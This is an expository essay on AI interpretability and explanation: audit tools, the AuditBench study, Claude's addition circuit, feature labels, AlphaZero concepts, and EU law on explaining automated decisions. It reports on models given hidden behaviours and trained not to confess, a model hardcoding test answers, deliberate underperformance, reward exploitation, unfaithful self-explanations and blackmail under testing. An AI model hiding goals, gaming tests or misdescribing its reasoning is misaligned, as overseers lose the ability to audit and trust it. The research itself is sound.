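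When the models gave no reasons or false ones, the two gradient methods raised prediction accuracy by about 3 to 5 points, and no other tool in the table raised it by more than half a point. When the models gave true reasons, asking for those reasons worked best, though relevance patching still beat having no extra information by 6 points. The predictor never had both the model's reasons and a tool in this comparison, so we can't tell from it what relevance patching would add to true reasons.

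A simple program also did well without using any internal information. It used only the fact that each rule was a decision tree, and took a vote among the trees that fitted the ten decisions. Its accuracy was 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. Knowing what kind of rule to expect therefore gave between about half and nearly all of the gain that relevance patching gave, which fits Günther and colleagues' point that recipients need background facts about the class of model.

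Zhong and colleagues then examined what the tools' scores reflected in 80 of the car-buying models. With relevance patching, more than half of the variation in the scores depended on whether a fact was part of the hidden rule. With the logit lens, only about 2% did, and nearly half depended on which fact it was. The logit lens could show that a model was processing a colour, but not whether the colour mattered. CHIVE's predictors had the same trouble with text that named a cause and an effect without connecting them, whereas a gradient itself links an input to the output.

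### Evidence that an investigator fails to use

The predictor in CHIVE and Pando knows which behaviour to look at, but an auditor often has to find it first. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. They implanted each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess; the second made confessions harder to get.

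The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and had one extra tool in most runs. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right.

With chat alone, Haiku succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful tools needed no access to the internals of the model being studied. One had that model continue raw text instead of replying as a chatbot, another had it write the user's next message, and a third supplied the opening words of its reply. When a second AI model wrote large batches of prompts for these tools, success rates rose to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% respectively. When Haiku had to write the prompts itself, the tools did no better than chat.

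Tools that use a model's internals helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had been trained less strongly not to confess it. The tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess.

Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers checked their output directly, yet did not help Haiku. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and examine three causes:

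- Investigators neglect tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, Haiku never tried it.
- Noisy output distracts them. When the researchers altered a model's activations to make it more honest, it often admitted to faults it didn't have, and Haiku pursued them. Its success rate with this tool fell to 22.3%.
- They don't turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but Haiku asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

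Mechanistic tools helped most when they gave Haiku a lead to follow up. With chat alone, Haiku detected one model's scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, whose features related to AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8. It succeeded in 15 with each of two of the tools that needed no access to the model's internals.

The gap is between having information and being able to use it. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, and a stronger investigator might use the same evidence better.

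### Why earlier auditing games looked better

In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another tries to find it. Earlier games had raised hopes for mechanistic tools. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 game in which three of four human teams discovered that a model had learned to exploit its reward system. In another game, teams that could only query the models failed to identify those that were underperforming on purpose. Natural language autoencoders, which gave no benefit in CHIVE, had helped an AI auditor find the hidden motive in Claude Haiku 3.5.

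Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to how researchers make such models. Narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on a small range of examples, leaves traces in the activations even when the conversation is about something else. In one game, an auditor could find a model's secret word by looking for a concept that was active as the model began its reply but appeared nowhere in the conversation. This method is useless for the randomNum mistake, because the user can already see the parameter names and needs to know that they matter.

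Training can also make a tool look worse than it is. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) studies model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a behaviour. It found that 80 of Pando's car-buying models had lost some of their general ability, and that their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original Gemma's. When the researchers retrained the models on the same rules, using a method that compares better and worse answers, much of the damage disappeared. The logit lens improved most at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Its poor results in Pando may therefore be partly due to damage in the models.

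Wang and colleagues also made versions of Llama-3.1-8B with biases in medical reasoning. All three internal tools they tried helped an AI auditor discover a tendency to choose lower doses for Asian patients, but one of them made the auditor worse at discovering a preference for treating young patients aggressively. Among the models with a gender bias, those that had kept more of their ability to chat showed fewer signs of the bias in their activations, so less damaged models are not always easier to audit. These are correlations, and they are inconsistent, so nobody can yet correct a tool's score for how a test model was made.

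### When the users are people

Nearly all the users in these experiments were AI models. Recent studies of people with mechanistic tools have measured other things than prediction.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a website where non-experts can read a model's activations as words and drag an activation from one prompt into another. For example, moving one from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into a sentence about the Colosseum changes the model's answer from Rome to Paris. The study compared PatchLens with an existing website that teaches the parts of a language model. Among 61 participants, PatchLens users averaged 7.4 correct answers out of 13, and users of the other website averaged 8.7. The difference could be due to chance, and the questions were about how language models work in general. In an earlier workshop, philosophy students found intriguing patterns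 in the activations, but one was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions" about the model's general behaviour.

In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) gave 18 computer science students simplified attribution and circuit diagrams with explanations written by an AI model. Even the novices answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly, but the study reports no scores for students without the tool, so we don't know how much it helped. The main circuit diagram overwhelmed many of the students.

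Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people to predict a model's behaviour using its self-explanations rather than a mechanistic tool. The explanations made both people and AI judges more accurate. The AI judges' gains depended heavily on their ability, averaging about 30 percentage points for the weaker of the two and 15 for the stronger, which already predicted reasonably well without help. A gain measured with one AI judge may therefore not carry over to another, let alone to a person.

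AI predictors may also need explanations less. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how other models would classify texts. On several datasets, the predictors scored above 70% without seeing an explanation or any example of the other model's output. Explanations added little. Poché and colleagues hypothesise that the predictors were classifying the texts themselves. This fits CHIVE less well, since predictors there had to judge the effect of an edit and often changed their minds after using a tool.

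Still, Opus 4.8 has access to a great deal of information about how language models go wrong. A person who knows less has more to gain from a good tool, but may also find it harder to read descriptions of activations at dozens of points in a text and pick out the one that matters. The experiments give some reason to doubt that today's activation-reading tools would help such a person much. To find out, researchers would need to have people predict a model's behaviour with and without such a tool.

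### When nobody can run the experiment

A defender of these tools could argue that CHIVE's test is irrelevant, because anyone who can edit a prompt can try the edit instead of using a tool to predict the result. Developers use the tools for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether Opus 4.6 refrained from blackmail because it had recognised that it was being tested. A tool might be useless for parameter names and still be valuable for these questions.

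Karvonen and colleagues agree that doing well on their test is not useful in itself. But they argue that researchers can't find out how far to trust a tool by using it on questions whose answers nobody knows, so they also need questions of the same form whose answers they can check. If a tool fails on the checkable questions, it deserves less trust on the others. Karvonen and colleagues concede that the argument is only as strong as the two kinds of question are similar.

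Another defence is that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which people then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined this by taking four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated with their autoencoder and describing them to two older Claude models, whose training data predated that work. For every behaviour, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Opus 4.5 named the mismatched translations behind the Russian replies in 6 of 10 attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made the causes easier to guess. An auditor with three plausible guesses still has to find out which one is right, and the tools gave no uplift on that task.

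The tools in CHIVE usually identified the relevant feature and the behaviour, but failed to show that the feature led to the behaviour. They may therefore still be good at detecting that a model has registered that it is being tested, but reading activations has not so far been a reliable way to find out whether this caused the model's good behaviour.

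## When the mechanism and the understandable account disagree

Claude 3.5 Haiku can describe one way of adding two numbers while using another. The team that traced its circuit for the capital of Texas asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Children learn this method at school, but the circuit the team traced for the same answer works differently.

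### Two accounts of one sum

The circuit has two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, using features that respond to numbers of roughly the right size. The other deals only with last digits. It contains a feature that is active when Claude adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. The researchers call this feature a lookup table because Claude seems to have memorised the sums of single digits. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

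Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests why Claude's description of how it adds doesn't match what it does. Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written. It had no such explanations of how to add in a single step, so it developed its own strategy during training.

The school method correctly shows why 95 is the right answer and how to check it on paper, but it is wrong about what happens inside Claude. Suppose an engineer replaced the lookup for 6 + 9 with one for 1 + 2. If Claude carried digits, the answer would be 83, because 1 + 2 leaves nothing to carry. If the circuit is right, the answer would be 93, because the tens come from the separate estimate.

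The researchers made a similar swap, but it doesn't distinguish the two accounts. They found the same lookup feature active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude had to add 36 to 1959 to get the year. When they replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A model that carried digits would also have predicted 1998, because 9 + 9 carries a 1 just as 6 + 9 does. The swap confirms that the feature controls the last digit, but the evidence against carrying comes mainly from the circuit diagram, which, like the Texas one, describes a replacement model. Anthropic says that the method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation even on short prompts.

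The accounts also predict different mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry will answer 85, but won't make that mistake with 32 + 54, where there is nothing to carry. If Claude works as the diagram shows, its typical mistake would come from an estimate that is off by more than five, which would make the answer ten too high or ten too low whether or not the sum involved carrying. A developer testing Claude's arithmetic would choose different sums depending on which account she believed.

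Only the circuit explains why the lookup feature is active in text where nobody has asked for a sum. One example is a table of astronomical measurements. A reading had started at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted about 39 minutes, so the next entry was likely to be 45.

### Right answers from a wrong description

Claude's description of how it adds predicts every sum that Claude gets right, because all correct methods of addition give the same answers. An explanation that pairs inputs with outputs as the model does will predict outputs well, even if the steps it describes are wrong. For example, the account of the lender's network described doubling the debt, but the network subtracted it twice.

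The description gives little uplift, though, since anyone who can add knows that Claude will probably answer 95. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compares an explanation's uplift with the largest improvement possible. If *A*₀ is an observer's accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ her accuracy with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

An observer whose accuracy rises from 70% to 79% has gained 9 of the 30 points available, so the NSG is 30%. If Claude always adds correctly and the observer can add, *A*₀ is already 1, so no explanation can improve it and the formula gives zero divided by zero.

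The study applied this measure to 18 language models and seven datasets, most of them tables about people. For example, a model might read a description of a patient, predict whether he had heart disease and explain its prediction. Five other models then tried to predict its answer for another patient in the data who differed in at most two respects. Across 7,000 such pairs, the NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% depending on the model. Averaged across models, it was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

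For the models examined, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and explained that when the numbers are equal it follows a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which revealed a bias towards sparing the women. Anyone who believed the explanation would have expected it to go straight on again.

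To test whether the explanations drew on self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each one with an explanation by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and the paper concludes that models have some privileged access to their own decision-making. But the borrowed explanations still produced around nine tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit came from what another capable model could also work out. The rest might not require a model to observe its own processing either. For example, training that leads a model to give education a lot of weight when predicting incomes may also lead it to mention education when explaining those predictions.

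Harry Mayne, one of the paper's two lead authors, had earlier reached a less encouraging result on a more demanding task. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for counterfactuals about their own predictions. For example, a model predicted from someone's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000, and was then asked to change those details so that it would predict the opposite. The data contained every combination of the features (1,920 in this example), so the researchers could record the model's prediction for each and see exactly where it changed.

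A counterfactual was valid if the model gave the opposite answer when asked afresh, and minimal if no smaller change would have been enough. When not asked for a minimal change, the models usually produced valid counterfactuals that changed far more than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to alter a house so that the model would predict a price above $1.5 million, 46% of the time it chose the largest house in the data, which had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models changed too little. On the income data, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three datasets, the models found a minimal counterfactual about 15% of the time, up from 3%.

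Poor arithmetic can't explain this, at least for the stronger models. In a separate test, o3 identified the nearest of four cases in all 1,000 trials. The models may not have tried to predict their own answers. In 30 samples of written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 70B, Mayne and colleagues found no explicit attempt to do this. When they told it to try, validity on the house data rose only from 21% to 23%.

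The two studies are compatible, because a model's explanation can identify which features matter without identifying where the answer changes. Suppose the lender used a language model that followed the same formula. The explanation "Your debts are high for your income" would correctly lead the refused applicant to expect a better score with lower debts. If the explanation also gave £7,500 as a low enough level of debt, she would pay off £500, score 15 and be refused again. If it included advice to clear her debts, she would be accepted after following it, but she would have paid off £8,000 when £3,000 was enough.

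Neither study shows how well self-explanations work outside small tables and yes-or-no answers. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain more varied behaviour, and those explanations misled the strongest predictors. The 2026 study tested newer models than the 2025 one, so newer models may be better at finding the point at which their answers change. But the lender doesn't have to rely on the model's self-explanation, because it can run the application again with the suggested figures before it sends the letter.

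### What a label leaves out

People can read the circuit a model uses to add 36 and 59 only because researchers gave its features names, such as "the sum is near 92". These names are usually based on the texts that activate a feature, so they can describe those texts accurately and still omit the feature's effect on the output.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is most active on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying the feature moved the model's output towards war. These findings are consistent, because the feature promotes the idea of war in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". But a developer who saw only the label "business competition" and amplified the feature to make a chatbot more commercial would get talk of war. An auditor who searched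 the labels for anything related to violence would miss the feature.

The researchers tested labels on thousands of features in four language models. In one test, a judge read a label and three sets of text, each written while a different feature was amplified, and had to pick the set that matched the label. Labels based on the words a feature promotes did better in this test than labels based on the texts that activate it, but did worse when the task was to say what activates the feature. The differences were as large as 15% to 30%, and labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best. *FADE* (2025) describes a similar case, in which descriptions of a feature that promotes words related to "trouble" were more faithful when they mentioned this effect.

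A label can also fail to identify the feature it describes. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measured how often different features share a label. If *N* features carry labels, and *n*ₐ of them have label *a*, the information that a label gives about which feature it refers to is

$$I=\log_2 N-\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

If two of four features are labelled "debt", one "income" and one "age", the labels supply 1.5 of the two bits needed to identify a feature, or 75%. The shared label leaves one bit of doubt in half of the cases.

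McCann applied the formula to 722 hand-labelled features from two small language models. The experts' labels supplied 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed to identify a feature, or 70%. After reading a label, someone would typically still be choosing among about seven features. About 82% of the features shared their label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". These 101 were not all alike. In their notes, the experts described one as active in algebra and another in scientific writing.

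A reader who is told that a model "used its plural-noun feature" can't know which of 101 features that refers to. The usual way of scoring labels doesn't reveal the problem, because it tests only whether a label predicts when a feature is active, and "plural nouns" could do that for all 101.

The 70% figure is probably not typical of labels in general. The most common labels in this collection mostly concern singular and plural forms, so the experts were naming many closely related features, and their labels averaged three words. McCann expects automatic labels to collide at least as often but hasn't tested this, and a twenty-word description could distinguish features that a three-word one can't.

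High scores can also hide errors in a feature's label. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), a feature labelled "search" scored perfectly, partly because the test compared texts that activated it with random texts, rather than with texts about searching that might not have activated it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a harder test for features that supposedly detect reasoning. A language model writes passages that contain no reasoning but might still activate the feature, and rewords passages of real reasoning in ways that might stop them from activating it.

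An applicant could easily miss out on a loan because of an incomplete label. Suppose unit 17 in the lender's network is labelled "debt" but counts student loans twice. An applicant earns £30,000 and owes £4,000 on a credit card and £2,000 on a student loan. The network counts her debts as £8,000 and gives her a score of 14. The lender refuses her and tells her, truthfully, that the debt unit lowered her score. She uses her £1,500 in savings to pay off part of the card, because it has the higher interest rate. Her score rises to 17, and the lender refuses her again. She would have scored 20 if she had paid off part of the student loan instead.

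### Concepts without names

Sometimes there is no good label because the model relies on a concept that people don't have. Chess programs are a natural place to look for such concepts, since they have played better than any human for decades. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers may use other concepts, or they may encode the familiar ones in a form that the test couldn't detect.

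In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract new concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to people. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared its activations along the continuation it preferred with those along weaker ones, and looked for a simple direction in the activations that separated the two. They treated each such direction as a possible concept.

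Most of the candidates were useless or already known, so the researchers filtered them:

1. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They kept a concept only if the training helped, and this stage eliminated 97.6% of candidates.
2. They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the concept better than patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

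Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts, working on three or four each. For each concept, they first solved about four puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
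| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first and two of the four new ones after studying AlphaZero's play.

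Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. It had only four participants and no comparison group that studied ordinary puzzles. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. The researchers doubt the latter, because players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway.

No one told the grandmasters what the concepts were. The researchers found it hard to put them into words without oversimplifying, and described one as roughly manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them from examples, so people may be able to grasp a concept that has no name. This counts against treating every unfamiliar concept as one of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "alien concepts", which humans could never understand. But the researchers had already filtered out any concept that a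 weaker version of AlphaZero couldn't learn, so the study can't show how many of a model's concepts people could acquire.

### Four ways out

When the true account is hard to follow, someone can translate it, teach its audience, give it to an expert, or replace the model with one that is easier to explain. Each has a different cost:

| Way out | Truth | Access | Performance of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
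| Translate the mechanism | Loses detail, and labels may mislead | Anyone who knows the words can read the result, but few can check it | Unchanged |
| Teach the audience | Loses little if the teaching works | Only people with time and background knowledge | Unchanged |
| Hand it to an expert | Keeps whatever detail the tools can recover | Everyone else depends on the expert | Unchanged |
| Build a simpler model | True of the new model, not the old one | Good if people understand the model's inputs | May fall or rise |

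Translating the mechanism into familiar words is the obvious choice when those words fit. Orgad and colleagues point out that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on something clinically relevant, not which pixels mattered. They consider translating internal signals into meaningful concepts a critical bottleneck. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes autoencoders that use ordinary English instead of a learned dictionary of features, which lets them skip the labelling stage. But a reader who can't see the activations can't spot the details these autoencoders invent.

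Teaching people the model's concepts preserves more of the mechanism, but it takes more effort than most audiences would make. The grandmasters had spent their lives on chess, and each worked through dozens of difficult puzzles to learn three or four concepts. A doctor might make that effort for a system she uses every day, but an applicant who deals with a lender once has little reason to, and she would need the lender to provide the examples.

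An expert can study the mechanism for people who can't, such as someone suing the lender. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that understanding the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. That much effort is reasonable for a fault that affects thousands of applicants, but not for every refusal. The applicant also has to trust the expert's conclusion or rely on her translation of it, which may again omit something important.

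Replacing the model with one people can understand ends the conflict for future decisions. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) did this for AI-text detectors, which some teachers use to check students' essays. They took features from a language model, had another model describe each in at most 20 words, and kept only those whose descriptions predicted fairly well how strongly the feature would respond to new documents. The new detector adds up weighted scores for these features, so it can list the ones that contributed most to a verdict.

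F1 scores a detector out of 100, rewarding it for catching AI-written texts and penalising it for false alarms. On texts like those used in training, the new detector scored 91.0 and an ordinary neural detector scored 98.0. On three less familiar collections, the new detector scored higher, with its largest lead being 92.2 to 75.2. A simpler model can therefore do better on texts that differ from its training data, though results from one kind of task don't show how often this happens.

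Dugan and colleagues also built a version from the neural detector's own activations. It stayed closer to the neural detector on familiar texts, with a score of 96.8, but it did almost as badly on the collection where the neural detector had scored 75.2.

A student flagged by the old detector could not learn why from the new one. Part of the new detector is also still complex. A language model with about two billion parameters computes its features, and the descriptions of those features can leave things out, just as other labels do.

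For addition, the equivalent of a simpler model is a calculator. The explanation "it used a calculator" is easy to understand, but Claude Opus 4.6's response to the rigged calculator suggests that even this explanation could be false. A developer who wants it to be true would have to take the answer directly from the calculator.

### What each view would choose for the sum

Someone who accepts Woodward's access condition would translate the raw circuit diagram for a general reader: "Claude estimated that the sum was about 92 and separately worked out that it ended in 5." The diagram itself is too hard for most people to understand. Claude's description is easy to understand, but according to it the tens digit depends on a carried 1, which is false if the diagram is right. A ten-year-old could follow the translation and use it to work out, for example, what Claude would have said if the last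 digit had come out as 3. Because estimates and last digits are familiar ideas, the translation loses little that the child would need. AlphaZero's concepts could not be translated in such a short sentence.

For an ontic theorist, the computation that produced 95 is the explanation, regardless of who can follow it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call Claude's description behaviourally faithful at best, because it gives the right outputs through the wrong intermediate steps. They would prefer the circuit diagram, but only as far as it matches what happens in Claude itself and not just in the replacement model. Craver could accept the sentence about 92 and 5 as a simplified report of the mechanism. He would reject the story about carrying, however well the audience understood it, for the same reason he rejects black holes in nerve cells.

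A pragmatist would choose the account according to what the person intends to do. A pupil who wants to check the answer should get the school method, because she can do it on paper and the circuit would only slow her down. It would be better to present the method as a way to check the sum than as a record of what Claude did, in case she later uses it to guess where Claude goes wrong. A developer who is choosing test sums should get the circuit, because it gives her a reason to look for answers that are wrong by ten even when there is nothing to carry. If she only has to decide whether to let Claude add up invoices unaided, she may need neither account, because Claude's error rate on a few thousand invoices would be more useful.

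## What the law requires of an explanation given to the person affected

European Union law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, and United States law makes lenders state their reasons for refusing credit. Both require an explanation to suit the person receiving it, and courts and regulators have had to decide what meets that requirement.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

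The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means. The phone company made the final decision here. But in 2023 the Court held that a credit score itself counts as such an automated decision if another company relies on it heavily, so an agency that only calculates scores can owe an explanation.

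The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal hard to understand. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that the agency had broken the law by not giving her meaningful information, or at least by not justifying its failure to do so. The Vienna city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had sent her nothing more. CK went back to court.

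The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what she needed. He listed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the agency to add a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires, and whether a person must be able to verify the explanation she receives.

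### What counts as an explanation

The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. A company does not meet this standard merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process, and the complexity of its system does not excuse it from giving an explanation.

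The Court does not count the complete formula as an explanation if the person cannot follow it, though an ontic theorist might regard it as the best explanation available. The Court's position is close to Woodward's access condition. It objects to complexity rather than to mathematics. The invented lender's rule, income minus twice the debt with a pass mark of 20, is simple enough that a letter setting it out in plain words could satisfy the ruling better than any paraphrase.

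The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be true, so a clear account of a calculation the agency did not use would not be enough. The Court said that if the agency's real profile of CK differed from the equally weighted result it had sent her, the agency must explain how it produced the real one.

The Court also compared how different language versions of the GDPR express "meaningful" information. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words that mean "useful", the Romanian uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish use "important". The English and German words can mean both that the information is easy to understand and that it has some value. The Court held that these meanings complement one another, so an explanation has to be both understandable and valuable.

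An explanation is valuable mainly for what it lets the person do next. The GDPR gives her the right to express her point of view and contest the decision, and the Court reasoned that she cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for it. This aim is practical but narrow, since an explanation could help CK argue that the agency had used the wrong address and still not help her get a phone contract.

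The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept, as one form of explanation, a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This closely resembles the counterfactuals that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017. That same year, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of individual decisions, but the Court has now found a "genuine right" to one.

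It did not say which changes a company should describe. The invented lender could truthfully write that the applicant would have succeeded with an income of £90,000. A judge might not accept that, but even a more realistic figure may reveal little about other applications, as the theorems of Günther and colleagues show.

### Whether she can check it

Before the Court ruled, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), one of its independent advisers, proposed a stricter test in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. He argued that the information must be complete enough for the person to verify that the method and criteria described to her really led to the result. The Court adopted much of his reasoning but did not repeat this condition. It said that people can check their personal data under another part of the same article. That would help CK to spot a wrong date of birth but not a false account of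 how the agency had weighted it.

Richard de la Tour's test is hard to combine with his view that companies need not disclose their algorithms. He accepted that an understandable explanation might not contain enough for anyone to verify it, and suggested that anonymised examples of similar cases could help people understand a decision. Such examples can also expose a false explanation. Suppose the invented lender claims to weigh income and debt equally, so that the score is income minus debt in thousands of pounds. If an applicant sees that someone with an income of £40,000 and debts of £5,000 scored 30 instead of 35, they know the claim is false. Examples that fit the claim would make it more credible but wouldn't prove it.

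### Showing the secret to a judge

The agency had refused to say more because its algorithm was a trade secret. The Court held that a company must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court if it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data. That body then weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

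Richard de la Tour expected few conflicts of this kind, because an explanation that a lay person can follow will rarely reveal an algorithm. That is plausible for a large network but not for the invented lender's rule, which is short enough to fit in the letter in full.

Whether inspection by a judge satisfies the access condition depends on what the judge tells the applicant. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that debts of £5,000 would have been low enough, but shows its formula only to the judge. The judge subtracts twice £5,000 from the applicant's income of £30,000, gets a score of 20 and confirms to her that the lender's statement is true. She already understood the statement but had no way of knowing whether it was true. Now she has good reason to believe it, so she can use the explanation without seeing the formula herself.

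Suppose the judge decides that even this figure would reveal too much, and tells her only that the lender applied its formula correctly. She learns that the refusal was not a miscalculation, but not what to change or dispute. Because the judge understands the decision, Railton's weaker requirement, that someone in the community has access, would be met, but the applicant would still not understand why she scored 14.

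The ruling limits this risk, because protecting a secret must not lead to a refusal of all information. It is less clear about who, if anyone, must check that the company's explanation is accurate. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority or court should do this, but the answer covers only weighing the interests. Data protection authorities could choose to verify an explanation, since they can demand any information they need for their work.

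An intermediary also has to understand what it receives. The Vienna court needed an expert to say what an adequate explanation would contain, and a judge who received the weights of a neural network would need much more help. The process is also slow, and few people would pursue it over €10 a month. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the judgment in Luxembourg, and the case then went back to Vienna for a decision on what she should receive.

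### The AI Act's duties to lenders and applicants

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds two duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, one towards the organisations that use them and one towards the people those organisations make decisions about. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, as the trade federation Leaseurope notes.

Article 13 protects deployers, the Act's word for organisations that use a system, such as a lender that buys a scoring model. The provider must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must also supply clear instructions covering matters such as the system's purpose, its accuracy and, where applicable, its ability to produce information that helps explain an output. This duty is close to the pragmatic view, since it depends on whether a professional user can make proper use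 of the output. A provider might try to comply by displaying SHAP values with every score, but a loan officer could still misread them as advice on which way each feature should change, as some of the people Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi interviewed did.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives the person affected a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, the European Commission's online copy). The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right can cover a refusal by a loan officer who took an AI system's score into account.

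The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that the right may have little practical effect because the GDPR already provides much of it. It may mainly be useful where a person makes a real decision with a model's help.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change the wording of either article but postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Article 13 will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one of the expected standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

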